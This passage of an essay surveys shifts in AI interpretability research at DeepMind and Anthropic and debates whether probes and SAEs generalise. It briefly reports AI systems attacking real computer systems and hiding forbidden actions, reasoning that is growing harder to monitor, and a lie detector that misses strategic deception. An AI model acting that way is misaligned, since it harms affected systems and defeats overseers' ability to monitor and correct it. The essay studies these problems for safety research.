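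The team now chooses tasks with measurable results as proxies for a longer-term safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. It considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it can't rule out success. Wiblin says more bluntly, in his introduction to an interview with Nanda, that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has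 reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Anthropic's team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize from their training. Lindsey says this includes describing models at several levels of abstraction, so the team no longer relies only on breaking them down into small components.

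According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), however, OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### When does success carry over?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* responds directly to the pragmatic approach. It accepts that researchers can judge methods by results on practical tasks, but argues that these results don't show when a method will work elsewhere. One of its examples is data in which sentiment and topic always change together. If a probe were trained on film reviews that are all positive and restaurant reviews that are all negative, it could score 100% by detecting films, but it would then score 50% on a new set in which half the reviews of each kind are positive.

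"The probe detects sentiment" and "the probe detects films" make the same predictions on the first set and different ones on the second. So even detection needs evidence that separates rival explanations once the inputs change. The test on harmful requests provided some because it included new jailbreaks, though only two.

Google DeepMind illustrates this danger with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so does well on a benchmark but fails on strategic deception. Its remedy is to keep testing in new conditions, which works for conditions that researchers can create today. For future models, researchers have to assume that something will stay the same, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* is right that they should state what it is.

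Other critics worry about what the field will neglect. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh says researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. That choice is too stark, because Google DeepMind counts successful predictions about interventions as a measurable task, and such predictions also test understanding. A commenter on the post makes a better case by asking whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

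Cammarata disputes the pessimism itself. He thinks that researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale, and that the field's outlook is far better than he had feared. If he is right, both laboratories may have overestimated how much work a full explanation would take.

### Cost, urgency and determinacy

The changes in priority provide little evidence about whether networks have determinate explanations. A team that has to explain an incident within months would set aside a ten-year project whether or not it would end in a unique answer. Lindsey's reasons are about urgency, and none implies that a model has several equally good explanations.

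Google DeepMind's reasons are more mixed, but most of them also concern difficulty. Self-repair makes a mechanism harder to measure but not indeterminate. Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs capture some of what smaller ones miss, which suggests that SAE errors reflect an unfinished description rather than a part of the activation with no readable content. The team's doubt about "true concepts" bears on determinacy, but experiments that compare SAEs with each other support that doubt better than the poor results of SAEs as detectors do.

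Cammarata's optimism is also mainly about the resources interpretability requires. The exception is that if researchers can read the neurons directly, they no longer have to choose between SAEs that give different results. They would still have to decide which neurons belong to a circuit, and in small language models separate groups of neurons could flip the same answer.
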